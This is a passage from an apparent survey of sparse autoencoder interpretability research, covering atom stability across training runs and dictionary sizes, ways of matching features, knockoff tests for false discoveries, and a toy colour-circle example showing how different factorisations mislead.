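If an atom is an artefact of the dictionary's size or the training data, it should change when they do. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) hypothesised that every activation is a non-negative sum of at most K directions from a fixed set. They proved that if the inputs cover enough combinations, any dictionary smaller than this set that fits exactly must use at least twice as many atoms for at least one input. Smaller dictionaries still recover the set's most common directions if they allow a suitable number of active atoms, which they also proved.

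*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* tests whether separately trained autoencoders learn the same atoms. It uses TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 atoms, trained on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. Two atoms counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom autoencoders had a match in every larger autoencoder. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of atoms matched, compared with at most 15% of PCA directions. The paper also reports evidence of features shared between autoencoders for different embedding models.

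Peng and colleagues also tested whether larger dictionaries keep general concepts as they add specific ones, using labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. Dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms recovered concepts best at every level of each hierarchy. For words that begin with "a", recovery of the general concept first got worse as the dictionary grew and then improved. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active atoms as the largest ones, so too tight a limit on active atoms may cause much of the splitting.

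This seems to contradict Dorrell's result that a general atom and a more specific one cannot coexist, but the objectives differ. Even partial absorption lowers an ℓ1 penalty, whereas only complete absorption helps meet a limit on active atoms. Peng and colleagues also assume that the strengths of the general and specific concepts vary separately, so one combined atom cannot represent both.

An atom that recurs across samples and dictionary sizes does not depend on any one of them, but it may still be an artefact that every run shares. For example, if the objective favours absorption, repeated runs can all produce the same absorbed "short" atom.

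Agreement across runs also does not show that the network uses a concept. An atom can be stable because it reflects a regular pattern in the inputs that is represented in one layer but not used in the next. For example, even if every run recovered GPT-2's circle of weekdays, that would not show that the model uses it to add days. Showing this requires intervening on the concept and checking whether the output changes as expected.

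The amount of agreement also depends on what counts as the same atom. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compared three measures: the cosine between the atoms, the similarity of their coefficients across inputs, and the similarity of the output changes when one removes each atom's contribution. They proved that the cosine can be 1 while the similarity of the coefficients is 0, and the other way round. If the rest of the network responds linearly through a matrix J, the similarity of the output changes is

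(similarity of coefficients) × cos(dᵢJ, dⱼJ)

Two orthogonal atoms can therefore have the same effect, if they are active together and J maps them to the same output.

The choice of matching method matters when one dictionary splits an atom that another keeps whole. Suppose one dictionary has a single dog atom, and another has two atoms in the same direction, one active on 64% of the dog inputs and the other on the remaining 36%. If the coefficient is the same throughout, the dog atom's coefficients have a similarity of √0.64 = 0.8 with those of the first atom and √0.36 = 0.6 with those of the second. A one-to-one matching would leave one of the two atoms unmatched. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which divides each atom's share of the total squared activation among its counterparts at the lowest total cost. With only these three atoms to match, it would assign 64%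 of the dog atom to the first counterpart and 36% to the second.

### Stable atoms with unstable codes

Two training runs can learn the same dictionary and still assign different atoms to the same input, because an overcomplete dictionary can have several exact codes for one input. Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that limits the number of active atoms has an equally accurate alternative that activates different atoms on some inputs.

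A penalty added to AbsTopK is meant to make the codes better determined by keeping the length of a reconstruction close to the length of its code. If m atoms may be active, the penalty takes the 2m atoms with the largest coefficients before selection and averages (λ − 1)² over the eigenvalues λ of their matrix of cosines. For two atoms with a cosine of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so the penalty is 0.25. In general, it equals the sum of the squared cosines between each pair of these atoms, divided by m. It therefore discourages overlap only between atoms that have large coefficients on the same input, which is a narrower target than OrtSAE's.

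Nelson and colleagues trained each model several times with different random seeds and matched the atoms between runs. The table gives results for the language model Pythia-160M and then for DINOv2. The last column is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Model | Mean cosine between matched atoms | Agreement on active atoms |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 / 0.836 | 0.398 / 0.519 |
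| AbsTopK | 0.873 / 0.862 | 0.631 / 0.524 |
| AbsTopK with the penalty | 0.858 / 0.846 | 0.526 / 0.585 |
| The same with a five-step encoder | 0.797 / 0.807 | 0.375 / 0.356 |

The penalty made the codes less stable on Pythia and more stable on DINOv2, and it slightly reduced the stability of the atoms on both. Nelson and colleagues also computed codes from the same dictionaries using a version of matching pursuit instead of the trained one-pass encoder. With this method, the penalty raised agreement on both models, from 0.398 to 0.472 and from 0.374 to 0.386. The penalty seems to have made the dictionaries better suited to unique codes, but it did not always make the trained encoder's codes more stable.

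On real activations, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable codes. On artificial data with random atoms, its runs had agreed almost perfectly (0.997). A method that is stable in a test on planted factors may therefore be less stable on a real network.

### Random baselines and false discoveries

A high score means little unless we know how a dictionary without learned concepts would score. The partly random baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, described in the first section, show that automated interpretability scores alone are not evidence that training found the network's concepts, though they do not show that the trained atoms are wrong.

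Chance is also a problem when researchers search a large dictionary for atoms related to a particular label, because some of the thousands of atoms will match it by accident. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of an atom's coefficients that has the same correlations with the other atoms but adds no information about the label. The method works as follows:

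1. Generate a knockoff for every atom.
2. Train a classifier with an ℓ1 penalty to predict the label from the atoms and their knockoffs together.
3. For each atom, compute W, the absolute size of its weight in the classifier minus that of its knockoff.
4. Find the smallest t for which (1 + number of atoms with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and keep the atoms with W ≥ t.

An irrelevant atom is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so the number of atoms that score well below their knockoffs estimates how many irrelevant atoms score well above theirs by chance. If the assumptions hold, on average at most 10% of the atoms kept are false discoveries.

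Enkhbayar applied the method to the 512 most active atoms of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, using film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. It kept 129 atoms, which implies that at most 11 others lost by the same margin. Enkhbayar concluded that the remaining 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow, because an atom for place names could represent a real concept unrelated to sentiment. An atom can also fail because another atom carries the same information, so a sentiment concept split across two atoms may be harder to detect than one represented by a single atom.

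The guarantee also depends on generating knockoffs from the right distribution. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian approximation, which is a questionable fit for coefficients that are never negative and often exactly zero. Even with perfect knockoffs, the test would only show that an atom helps predict a human label. The network might not use that atom when it processes sentiment.

### A colour circle and a wheel

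The three constraints can lead to different accounts of the same network. Suppose a network represents photographs of toy cars with three numbers. The first two are the coordinates of the car's hue on a circle of radius 1, with red at 0° and yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta following at 60° intervals. The third is 1 if a wheel is visible and 0 if not. All hues are equally common, and a wheel is visible in half the photographs of each hue.

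| Factorisation | What it can return | Test that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative code, four atoms | Red, green, blue and wheel | Another random seed |
| Non-negative code, twelve atoms, one active | Separate atoms for red cars with and without a wheel, and so on | A smaller dictionary, comparing when atoms are active |
| Blocks of two | The hue plane, and a wheel atom that also contains some red | Steering, or photographs of wheels alone |
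| Blocks of three | One block for hue and wheel together | A check for independent parts within the block |
| Orthogonal atoms (PCA) | Wheel, a red–cyan scale and a second colour scale | Another sample of photographs |

With non-negative coefficients, at least three atoms are needed to cover the circle. Red, green and blue work because red plus green gives exactly yellow: (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87). But yellow, cyan and magenta work equally well, as do any other three hues 120° apart, and an ℓ1 penalty favours none of these sets over the others. Someone might report after one run that the network builds its colours from red, green and blue, but a second run would probably return a different three.

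With twelve atoms and only one active at a time, the best dictionary has about six atoms for hues with a wheel and six for hues without one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls such atoms landmarks, points that sample a curved shape instead of spanning it. The wheel no longer has its own atom, but comparing this dictionary with the smaller one by cosine alone could miss the change. The old wheel atom has a cosine of 0.71 with the atom for a red car with a wheel, just above a matching threshold of 0.7. The correlation between when the two atoms are active is only 0.30.

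An orthogonality penalty on these twelve atoms would help by discouraging separate atoms for a red car with and without a wheel. But it would also push apart neighbouring hues, whose cosine of 0.5 reflects the real shape of the hue circle.

Blocks of two come closest to the true structure, because representing every hue with one active block requires that block to contain the whole hue plane. However, the wheel never appears without a colour, so its direction is not fixed. If the wheel atom points along (0.5, 0, 1), the hue block can subtract the extra red without changing the fit or the number of active blocks. Steering with this atom would add a wheel and make the car redder. With blocks of three, one block can hold both the hue plane and the wheel, so photographs with wheels need one active block instead of two. Engels and colleagues' test for reducible features would detect this merger,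 because the wheel is independent of the hue.

After centring, PCA finds the wheel direction and the hue plane correctly. But the hues vary equally in every direction within the plane, so PCA's two colour axes are arbitrary and will rotate from one sample to the next. If wheels were visible only on hues within 90° of red, PCA would also mix the concepts. Its first component would be about (0.83, 0, 0.56), part red and part wheel, although the red and wheel directions are still orthogonal in the network. Photographs in which hue and wheels vary independently would reveal the mistake.

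The network might not use even the correct plane to make its decisions. One could test this by rotating the hue coordinates in 60° steps and checking whether the network names the next colour after each step. If later layers only distinguish red cars from all others, changing green to cyan would not change the answer.
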